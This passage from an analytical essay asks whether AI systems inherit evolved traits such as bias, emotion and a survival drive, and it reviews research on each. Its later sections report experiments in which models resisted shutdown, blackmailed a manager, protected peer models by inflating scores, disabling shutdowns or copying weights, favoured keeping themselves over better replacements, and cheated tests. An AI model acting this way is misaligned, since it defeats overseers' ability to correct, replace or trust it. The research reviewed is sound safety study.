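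*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops the mathematics further and raises the possibility that critical periods come from learning itself, whether or not the learner is alive. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) objects that these networks have critical periods only because experimenters damaged half the input and the other half took over. This doesn't make the networks a worse model of a kitten with one eye closed, since experimenters did the same thing to the kitten. But it does weaken the idea that critical periods occur in all learning, and language provides a direct test of that idea.

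### A second language for a language model

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than those who start early. Adults who emigrate also seldom forget their first language entirely, whereas Korean children adopted in France did, including some who had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. One theory is that the brain matures on a schedule and becomes less plastic. Another is that learning a first language itself fixes the brain's connections in place.

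In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning alone is enough to produce critical period effects. They trained two types of language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens of each language and going through them six times. Some models were trained on both languages from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others finished training on German or Finnish before they were given any English.

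The late starters learned English as well as the early ones, or slightly better, which is the reverse of what happens in people. In another experiment, models that learned English first and then switched completely to another language lost almost all their English. Extending the training from six passes to 48 did not prevent this loss.

The researchers then made the models less plastic on purpose. When second-language training began, they replaced the usual error L₂ with

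L = L₂ + λR,

where R grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of first-language training. It penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most to the first language, as measured by Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both human effects now appeared together. The models kept much of their first language and learned the second one badly. With a very large λ they hardly learned it at all.

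Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, repeated the comparison with speech. Their models learned from recordings of adults talking to small children, about 80 to 110 hours per language, and switched languages at one of ten points in training. Again, neither human effect appeared. Models that switched later tended to distinguish the sounds of the second language better, and they forgot more of the first.

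### Why pictures and languages gave different results

Blurring the pictures and delaying a language are different kinds of deprivation. The closest counterpart to blur would be a childhood with no language, which some deaf children have. Those who first learn sign language late do not fully catch up with people who grew up with it. Neither Constantinescu and colleagues nor Koga and colleagues tried to simulate this, because a model would first have to train on something other than language. Their models began with a complete human language, and much of what a model learns from one language helps it learn the next.

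Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked inside speech recognisers trained on one language and then switched permanently to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. Models that switched from German to French ended up recognising German no better than a model that ignored the sound. Their final accuracy in French was within 0.1 percentage points of that of models trained only on French, but they reached 80% accuracy with 30% fewer training steps, so learning German first had helped.

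Yet the "adopted" models' representations were still slightly more German-like than those of models never trained on German. The difference was in the lowest four of their twelve layers, which process sound before speech sounds are identified. Across the languages in the study, adopted models relearned their lost language 14% faster than other models learned it for the first time. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model without this early exposure.

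Plantinga and colleagues propose that low layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them. This would explain why blur does permanent damage and upside-down pictures do not. It would also explain the language results, since a first language leaves lower layers that the second can largely use as they are. The German traces are not evidence of a critical period in the full sense, though, because they did not block any learning.

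 They are closer to what psychologists call savings, the quicker relearning of something apparently forgotten.

The training procedures differed as well. Constantinescu and colleagues restored the full step size when the second language began, as engineers normally do when they retrain a model, and they acknowledge that this may have made their models artificially plastic. They also suggest that size matters, because much smaller networks in earlier research did lose their plasticity and modern models may have spare capacity. The picture and language experiments differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

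### What each experiment refutes

Achille and colleagues refuted the claim that a critical period requires a biological clock. Their network had a critical period even in runs with a constant step size, where it had no clock. This does not rule out a clock in kittens. Raising cats in the dark can lengthen the critical period, so age alone does not determine when it ends, but chemistry and experience may both be involved. Achille and colleagues suggest that animals may lose connections because learning has already settled, rather than learning settling because connections are lost, and they leave that for biologists to test.

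Constantinescu and colleagues refuted the claim that successful learning always produces the human pattern. A defender of that claim could fairly reply that their models had not learned successfully enough, since the GPT-2 models scored about 75% on BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM contests, compared with 89% for people. But it would be surprising if a somewhat better grasp of grammar reversed both results. The experiment is only weak evidence that the human pattern is innate, as the researchers acknowledge, because some other learner without a clock might still show it.

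The two results are compatible because learning can produce a critical period without a biological cause, but does not always do so. A forecast about AI therefore has to specify what the system learns first, what it must learn later and how its developers train it. Even a severe critical period would matter less to a developer than to a kitten, because the developer can return to a copy saved before the damage or train a new network.

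### The limits of removing a cause

A language model lacks a maturing brain, but it also lacks ears, a family and any reason to talk to people. When a feature of human learning doesn't appear in the model, any of these differences could be responsible. Conclusions are safer when the feature does appear, because none of the missing things can be necessary for it. But the model may produce the feature differently, so its presence doesn't reveal how humans produce it.

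Putting the suspected cause back into the same machine is a better experiment, because only one thing changes. Adding a penalty on changing weights showed that a loss of plasticity is enough to produce both human effects in these models, but not that the brain loses plasticity in this way. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, λ, to make the models equally good at both languages, and they do not claim that the effects are the same size as in people.

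A result from a single architecture can refute a claim about all learners but cannot establish one. GPT-2, RoBERTa and the speech models of Koga and colleagues are all transformers, so they may agree because of their shared design, much as birds and mammals share traits inherited from a common ancestor. Small changes in design can also reverse a result. Kleinman and colleagues found no critical period in shallow networks, and they made deep networks much more resilient by also training them to reconstruct one input from the other. If they had tested only one design, they could have concluded either that networks have critical periods or that they do not, depending on which one they chose. Schaeffer's study of thousands of navigation networks is a better example to follow, because it shows how often a feature appears as the design varies.

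Experimenters also have to make sure that the cause they removed has not come back in another form, as a clock nearly did through the shrinking steps of gradient descent. Training data can bring a cause back too. A language model has no ancestors that struggled to survive, but it learns from text written by people whose ancestors did. If it resists being switched off, that alone does not show that a learner with no connection to evolution would do the same.

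## What does AI take over from evolved minds by learning from human text?

People favour their own group, judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion, and cut corners when they are desperate. A system can predict what people write more accurately if it accounts for these tendencies, so training on text can produce the same tendencies in a machine that never evolved. A trait that AI acquires by this *imitation route* need not be a feature of all intelligence, and may even be an accident of primate history.

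A network needs some method of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. If it is continuing a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, representing what each of them wants and knows helps. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a model trained to continue human text to an author who has to understand the characters in a novel. An author can write a convincing murderer without being one, and a base model can likewise produce both kind and spiteful characters. The model learns from human text how to reproduce many human traits, and it reproduces some of them more readily than others.

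### "We are" and "They are"

Even a trivial distinction between groups, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, can lead people to discriminate against the other group. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models for this tendency. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

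In the 56 models that could simply continue from the two opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. Sentences from web pages that developers use as training text showed the same pattern, with odds 68% and 70% higher, respectively.

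The researchers then trained some of the models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats, which raised the first figure from 86% to 361% and the second from 83% to 550%. When they repeated this training in a small GPT-2 model without the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they", the bias stayed near its original level or fell below it. This is strong evidence that text can cause the bias, but less direct evidence about where the original bias came from, because the researchers did not train a set of models from scratch on unbiased text, which would have cost too much.

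Training on human preferences weakened the bias but did not always remove it. In real conversations with chatbots, the models' sentences still showed it (80% and 57%). The users showed more hostility to outsiders (158%) than the models did.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese models with Mandarin prompts. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they report that these models show the bias too. Training the models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent. Several models also wrote more toxic sentences after the feminine form of "they" than after the default form, a difference that English tests could not have revealed.

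### Believable conclusions

People often accept the invalid argument "all dogs are animals, some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets" because its conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "cats" in place of "pets". In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new problems of this kind to people and to five language models. The people and all five models answered more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The models also tended to be more confident on the problems that people answered faster.

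In another test, the Wason task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People need to turn over the D and the 7 to check it, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but they often choose the D and the 3. They do better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. But their mistakes differed from people's. They were less likely to pick the two cards the rule mentions, and more likely to pick a card such as the F, which cannot break the rule.

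Some psychologists explain the human result by an evolved mechanism for social reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a more general explanation may be possible, since the models have no such mechanism built in. But their experiment doesn't settle whether the models copied human mistakes from the text, or whether people and models both learned to rely on belief because most of what they encounter is believable. Only the second would count against the evolutionary explanation. If people do have an evolved mechanism, its effects will show in what they write, and a model could copy those effects without having the mechanism.

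Training the models to follow instructions did not consistently change these effects. The models, which included PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what imitation can produce than of how today's models reason.

### Emotions without hormones

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. The researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the stories for one emotion, aₑ, and subtracted the average over all emotions, ā:

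vₑ = aₑ − ā.

After removing patterns that also occurred in neutral text, the researchers could use the vector vₑ to measure how strongly any other text evoked emotion e. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the vector for terror was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000, though the messages differed by a single digit.

The vectors differed mainly along two dimensions, which resembled the pleasantness and intensity that psychologists use to describe human emotions. For 45 emotions that people had also rated, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers did not find this surprising, because much simpler word statistics might give a similar result.

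Stronger evidence came from adding a vector to the network's activity while it worked. In one experiment, the model had to write programs to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In another scenario, an early version of the model learned that another system was about to replace it, and adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. A psychologist who expected desperation to encourage cheating would have predicted the result correctly.

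The mechanism is very different from human emotion. A language model has no hormones or heartbeat. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. They also represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The model can retrieve earlier emotional content through its attention mechanism, so it can write consistently without staying in one emotional state. These findings don't show whether the model feels anything.

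Post-training changed how active the emotion vectors were but kept much of the base model's pattern. Before a reply, vectors such as "gloomy" and "brooding" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. Developers can therefore alter the emotions a model imitates, sometimes in ways that don't suit a cheerful assistant.

### The assistant as a character

If a base model can produce many characters, post-training may work mainly by selecting and refining one of them. Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, call this idea the persona selection model and call the resulting character the Assistant. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar, and why another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person wearing a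 navy blazer and a red tie.

The theory also helps predict the effects of training. After researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, the models expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. When the prompts asked for flawed code, the same training did not have this effect, because following an instruction is not a sign of malice.

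Some of the characters in the training text are machines. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Imitating human text can thus give a model traits that people imagined and no organism has.

Language models also make mistakes that few human characters would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it properly. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any strange behaviour to a failed portrayal. The theory needs an independent account of when the portrayal will fail.

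### Errors from predicting the next word

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that a system trained to predict likely text will do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. Someone who moves each letter back by hand should do about equally well whatever the message says.

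Bayes' rule shows how the error could arise. Let x be the coded message, and let A and B be two possible decodings. Then

log [P(A|x) / P(B|x)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(x|A) / P(x|B)].

The first term on the right compares how likely A and B are as pieces of text, ignoring the message. The second measures how strongly the message favours A. Suppose A is correct, but B is 1,000 times as likely as a piece of text. An exact decoder would rule out B. A network that decodes only roughly might estimate that the message favours A by 100 to 1, and would then rate B 10 times as likely as A.

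Training a model to reason reduces these errors but does not necessarily remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers but only 47% of those with the least likely. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of familiar tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% when using the first, although it used far more tokens for the second-letter version.

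Some newer models still have preferences of this kind. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters don't favour any shift, so the second term of the equation is zero and any preference must come from the first. Each model preferred some shifts to others. These models are small, though, and it is an open question whether the leading models of 2026 still make the errors that o1 made. High accuracy would not show that they lack these preferences, because a model can answer every question correctly and still need more steps for the unlikely answers.

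Models can also imitate the form of human thinking without gaining its benefits. A reasoning model sometimes writes that it will reconsider and then changes its approach, like a person who has had a sudden insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such changes were uncommon in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and that answers were usually less accurate after one. This does not prove that the changes did harm, because the models may have changed approach mostly on problems that were too hard for them, but it gives no reason to think the changes helped.

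### What a psychologist can predict

A finding about people can transfer to a model through imitation if human writing carries the trait and later training has not removed it. This bridge premise includes no claim about evolution or brain chemistry, and researchers can test both parts, as Hu and colleagues did by measuring the bias in training text and comparing models before and after further training. Where the premise holds, someone who studies prejudice or emotion may predict a model's behaviour better than an engineer who knows only its architecture.

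The same expert's explanation may not apply to a model. A biologist might attribute group loyalty to kinship, because helping relatives spreads shared genes. That may be right about people, but a model has no relatives, and the theory doesn't predict that deleting sentences from its training text would reduce its bias. Similarly, a hormonal explanation of fear might suggest that a model will stay agitated after a threat has passed. Its emotion vectors give no reason to expect that, though it might still write as if agitated if people in stories stay agitated. The psychologist's forecasts are most likely to hold in situations that people have often written about.

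Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as one would about a person. McCoy and colleagues conclude in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that one should not evaluate language models as if they were human. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because human psychology can help predict what a model will attempt, and the training objective can help predict where it will make mistakes. McCoy and colleagues start by asking what pressures shaped the system, as biologists do when they study an organism. That method works well for AI if one considers the pressures of training rather than those of human evolution.

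### Systems trained by trial and reward

A system that learns without human examples cannot acquire human traits by imitating people. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman skill at chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning alone. If such a network resembles a human player, the cause must be the game, the network's design or a constraint that the network and the player share.

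Most language models fall in between, because they learn from text first and from rewards later. Marks and colleagues expect training on rewards to reuse the characters already in the network, since adapting one is easier than building a new source of goals, but they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models seemed to learn new chess skills from scratch.

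Their own coin-toss test shows that post-training can create a preference that affects what the model writes outside the Assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which heads meant a harmless problem about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model, which had no post-training, usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

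Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became less useful as developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, though this is an impression, not a measurement. They think the theory could fail for models trained in settings far from anything in human writing, such as directly operating hundreds of scattered factories.

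## Will a machine that did not evolve try to survive?

A language model can pick up the fear of death from human writing, much as it picks up prejudice, and a system with a job to do has a reason to keep running until it has finished. Zador and LeCun considered neither point when they argued in Scientific American that AI will lack a survival instinct because it never had to evolve one. Researchers have since told dozens of models that they were about to be shut down or replaced, and recorded what the models did.

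### Dominance and survival

Zador and LeCun argue that machines will not take over the world, so most of their evidence concerns dominance. They regard intelligence as a tool, like horns or sharp claws, that helps an animal get what it wants without determining what it wants. They argue that people associate intelligence with power because the two went together in our often violent primate ancestors. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, and orangutans live largely alone. In both species, the fighting is among males competing for mates, so Zador and LeCun link the urge to dominate with testosterone rather than intelligence.

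The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same point with the example of women, whom he describes as a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes him in an essay for Human Progress and adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation. So do elephants and orangutans. These examples are good evidence that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate, but they give no reason to think that it can exist without a drive to survive.

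Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine that did not evolve will not try to survive. This follows only if nothing except natural selection makes a system act to keep itself running, and they offer no evidence for that premise. Without it, their inference has the same flaw as concluding that a patient who does not have influenza cannot have a fever. They cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people, to illustrate that designers can choose a machine's goals. But Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence, so designers could choose survival too, though Boudry thinks they would be foolish to do so.

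### How a goal becomes a reason to keep running

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 described a source of self-preservation that needs neither evolution nor a deliberate choice by designers. According to their thesis, *instrumental convergence*, agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in steps:

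1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. Avoiding shutdown is part of preserving oneself, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

Fear plays no part in this. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

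A short calculation shows when the reason applies. Let U be the value of the outcome, judged by the agent's goal, if the agent keeps running, and P the value if someone presses its off button. Let g be the probability of a press if the agent does nothing, and f the lower probability if it interferes. By interfering, the agent raises the expected value by

[fP + (1 − f)U] − [gP + (1 − g)U] = **(g − f)(U − P)**.

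Suppose a finished job is worth 1, an unfinished one is worth 0, and a machine can interfere with its off switch to cut the probability of a press from 100% to 20%. Interfering before the job is finished then gains 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Once the job is finished, being switched off no longer changes the outcome, so the gain is zero. An animal still fears death after finishing what it was doing, so experimenters can distinguish an instinct to survive from a reason to survive by testing whether a machine still resists being switched off after its job is done.

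The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent trained to obey might well care about both. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once someone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop.

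Thorstad mainly objects to the move from step 1 to step 2. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and something that serves one goal may not serve all of them on balance. This is a sound objection to the claim that self-preservation is inevitable. But it means that whether an agent tries to survive depends on its goals and how it weighs them, and the fact that it did not evolve does not determine either.

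### Does training give a system goals of its own?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepts the logic of instrumental convergence but doubts that its condition holds. In *The Resource Frame*, substantially revised in January 2026, he points out that the thesis covers only systems that act on final goals, not those that merely reason about them. Developers select weights that reduce error, network designs that learn efficiently and data that lead to the behaviour they want. They do not select for a system's own persistence at any of these levels. Drexler argues that the default result is a system that applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one. He thinks this holds even for reinforcement learning, where rewards serve to adjust the weights, because training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

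Drexler is more careful than Zador and LeCun because he allows that a machine without an evolved survival instinct can still behave as if it had one. It might learn this behavior from human text or reinforcement learning, or designers might build it to maintain goals over time. He sees these as particular conditions that developers can change, unlike the need to survive, which shaped every feature of an animal.

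Training may also accidentally encourage self-preservation. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, cites a 2023 study in which language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But that study used questionnaires, and a model's answers may not match its actions.

Drexler argues that his claim is easier to prove because he needs to show only that some designs avoid becoming dangerous autonomous agents, while his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become one. He is right about the logic, but companies may not use the safe designs, and they already build agents to pursue a goal over many steps. He also describes final goals as long-term by definition, but in the calculation above, a goal that takes ten minutes is enough to give a system a reason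 to avoid a shutdown due in five.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. They aim to win, in a loose sense, yet none resists being switched off just before checkmate. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, and it represents only the game. An agent that can run commands on its own computer has more options.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models used a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for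 Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above any other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro that varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 runs for each variant.

| Variant | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes before the model can submit its answers | 7% |
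| The same, with advance notice that it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| The same clear statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is too high as a measure of resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save results or submit early. But in some runs where the model had advance notice, it tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the permission to run it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully when the instructions were clear, and also when the shutdown came after the task.

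A survival instinct should make a model resist shutdown whether or not it has finished its work, and resist most when it expects to be wiped. Gemini complied fully once its answers were in, and it did not resist most when it expected to be wiped. Both results are what we would expect if it resisted in order to finish its task. But some of the resistance may have another explanation. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original instructions, it considered whether getting past the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

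The DeepMind team blames ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive. A reader objected in the comments below the post that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning exactly as instrumental convergence describes, even if clear instructions can outweigh that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow form of instrumental convergence, limited to the task at hand, and are not evidence that models generally try to preserve themselves. Either way, the case counts against the premise that Zador and LeCun rely on, because models interfered with their own shutdown without showing any sign of an instinct.

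### Blackmail, and how much the prompt matters

The best-known experiment is by Lynch and colleagues, who tested 16 models in 2025. In one scenario, a Claude model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so models may have treated them as problems to solve. The models also sometimes reasoned about the good of the company rather than their own interests. Boudry notes that sympathetic colleagues in the emails lamented the shutdown as if a friend faced execution, and he thinks the model simply continued the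 story. He may be right about the cause, but an agent continuing a story could still send the threat if it had a real email account. Boudry himself cites this risk as a reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. Three reviewers scored each study on how well it measured the property, how much of the property it covered and how far its results would apply outside the experiment. For self-preservation, they assessed the study by Lynch and colleagues and a 2024 study in which models reasoned about how to protect their existing preferences from further training. Both studies pointed towards self-preservation, and both received the middle score, "proceed with caution", on all three criteria. The review therefore rates self-preservation in near-future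 AI as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Its literature search ended in August 2025.

In later experiments, the results depended strongly on the prompt. Jannes Elstner summarises a 2026 study that put agents in four realistic settings where they could scheme to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Without special prompting they almost never did, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and goal-seeking could produce high rates, but passages from the prompts of real products rarely did. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found misbehaviour in 2% to 3% of simulated runs with Gemini models, and close to none when they made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

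In *SchemeArena* (2026), by contrast, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of trials when the prompt gave them an explicit long-term goal. The example goal it prints is to make others dependent on the model so as to "ensure your continued deployment". A model that pursues this goal is following an instruction to survive, so the high rates are poor evidence that models adopt survival as a means to some other end. They do support Drexler's view that a model's behaviour depends on whether it has a goal to act on.

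### Models that judge their own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for self-preservation without threatening them. The researchers asked each model whether an organisation should replace an AI system with one that scored better on average, by at most 5 percentage points. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the existing system and once as its successor. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent model would give the same answer in both roles. The researchers counted the cases in which a model chose to keep the existing system when playing that system, but to replace it when playing the successor.

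Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first. In the role of the existing system, models often invented switching costs and risks that they dismissed when playing the successor. The bias was greatest when the two systems were nearly equal, and either choice was easiest to justify. Reasoning reduced the bias. In one Qwen model, the rate was 77% for the version that doesn't reason first and 33% for the version that does.

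The models may have been defending an assigned role rather than their own existence, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she represents. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral judge, whose verdicts were usually closer to the successor's. This suggests that playing the existing system distorts a model's judgement, but it does not rule out the role explanation, because the neutral judge had no side to argue for. A better control would be to have a model represent a system other than itself and see whether it defends that system as strongly.

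Models accepted replacement more readily when the successor was related to them. When the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the existing system, the Qwen model's rate fell from 77% to 68% without reasoning, and from 33% to 17% with it. In a test with real products, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. The researchers can't tell whether this preference comes from training data about product families or from deliberate tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement in at least half of trials, including models with lower test scores, so its low rate may reflect too much deference rather than good judgement.

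### Models that protect other models

An unfinished task can't explain every case. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song gave eight models routine work at a fictional company, such as grading another AI model or managing the files that held its weights. If a model did the work faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying the weights to another server.

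*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. Such emphasis had raised the rates in earlier experiments. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and in 1% of trials alone.

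Instrumental convergence does not explain this well, because saving the peer worked against the task. General caution about deleting files might explain some of it, but not why models did more for peers that had cooperated with them. Song's team suggests several explanations, including role-playing, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) describes another explanation, that models reproduce the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, which they could have acquired by the imitation route.

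### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found one another on an unauthorised message board and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible.

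This is strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal far beyond what anyone authorised, but not that they have a drive to survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. An agent whose main goal was to keep running would have refused. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were running out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. We would also expect agents to volunteer in that situation if running mattered to them only as a way to pass the test.

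### An instinct or a reason

Zador and LeCun are right that AI has not inherited a survival instinct, and the experiments support them better than their own examples do. When the request was worded clearly, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own destruction 1,000 times out of 1,000, which an animal with a survival instinct would not do. Such an instinct could still arise if selection began to act on AI systems themselves.

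An AI without an evolved survival instinct may still act to preserve itself if it needs to keep running to achieve a goal. Unlike an instinct, which would make a system resist shutdown at any time, this reason lasts only as long as the system is pursuing the goal, and other considerations can outweigh it. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing how long a system's tasks last, what it can do to the computer it runs on, and whether its developers have made clear that shutdown takes priority. *SchemeArena* warns that more goal-directed agents may infer hidden objectives from much weaker cues than today's models need. Whether they do will depend on how developers train them, and the fact that AI did not evolve does not guarantee that they won't.

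## When does natural selection act on AI systems?

Natural selection doesn't need genes or cells, and developers already improve prompts, programs and whole agents by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. Zador and LeCun took it for granted that machines do not evolve, but since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether such selection could give AI the self-serving instincts that evolution gave animals.

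### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 Richard Lewontin, who later wrote about spandrels with Gould, set out what natural selection requires. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, list his conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

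A population of computer files can meet all three. Suppose that one in every 1,000 copies of a software agent has a changed line in its instructions. In each round, the changed agents leave 105 copies for every 100 that the same number of ordinary agents leave, and the old copies disappear. The ratio of changed to ordinary agents then grows by 5% a round:

ratio after n rounds = (1/999) × 1.05ⁿ.

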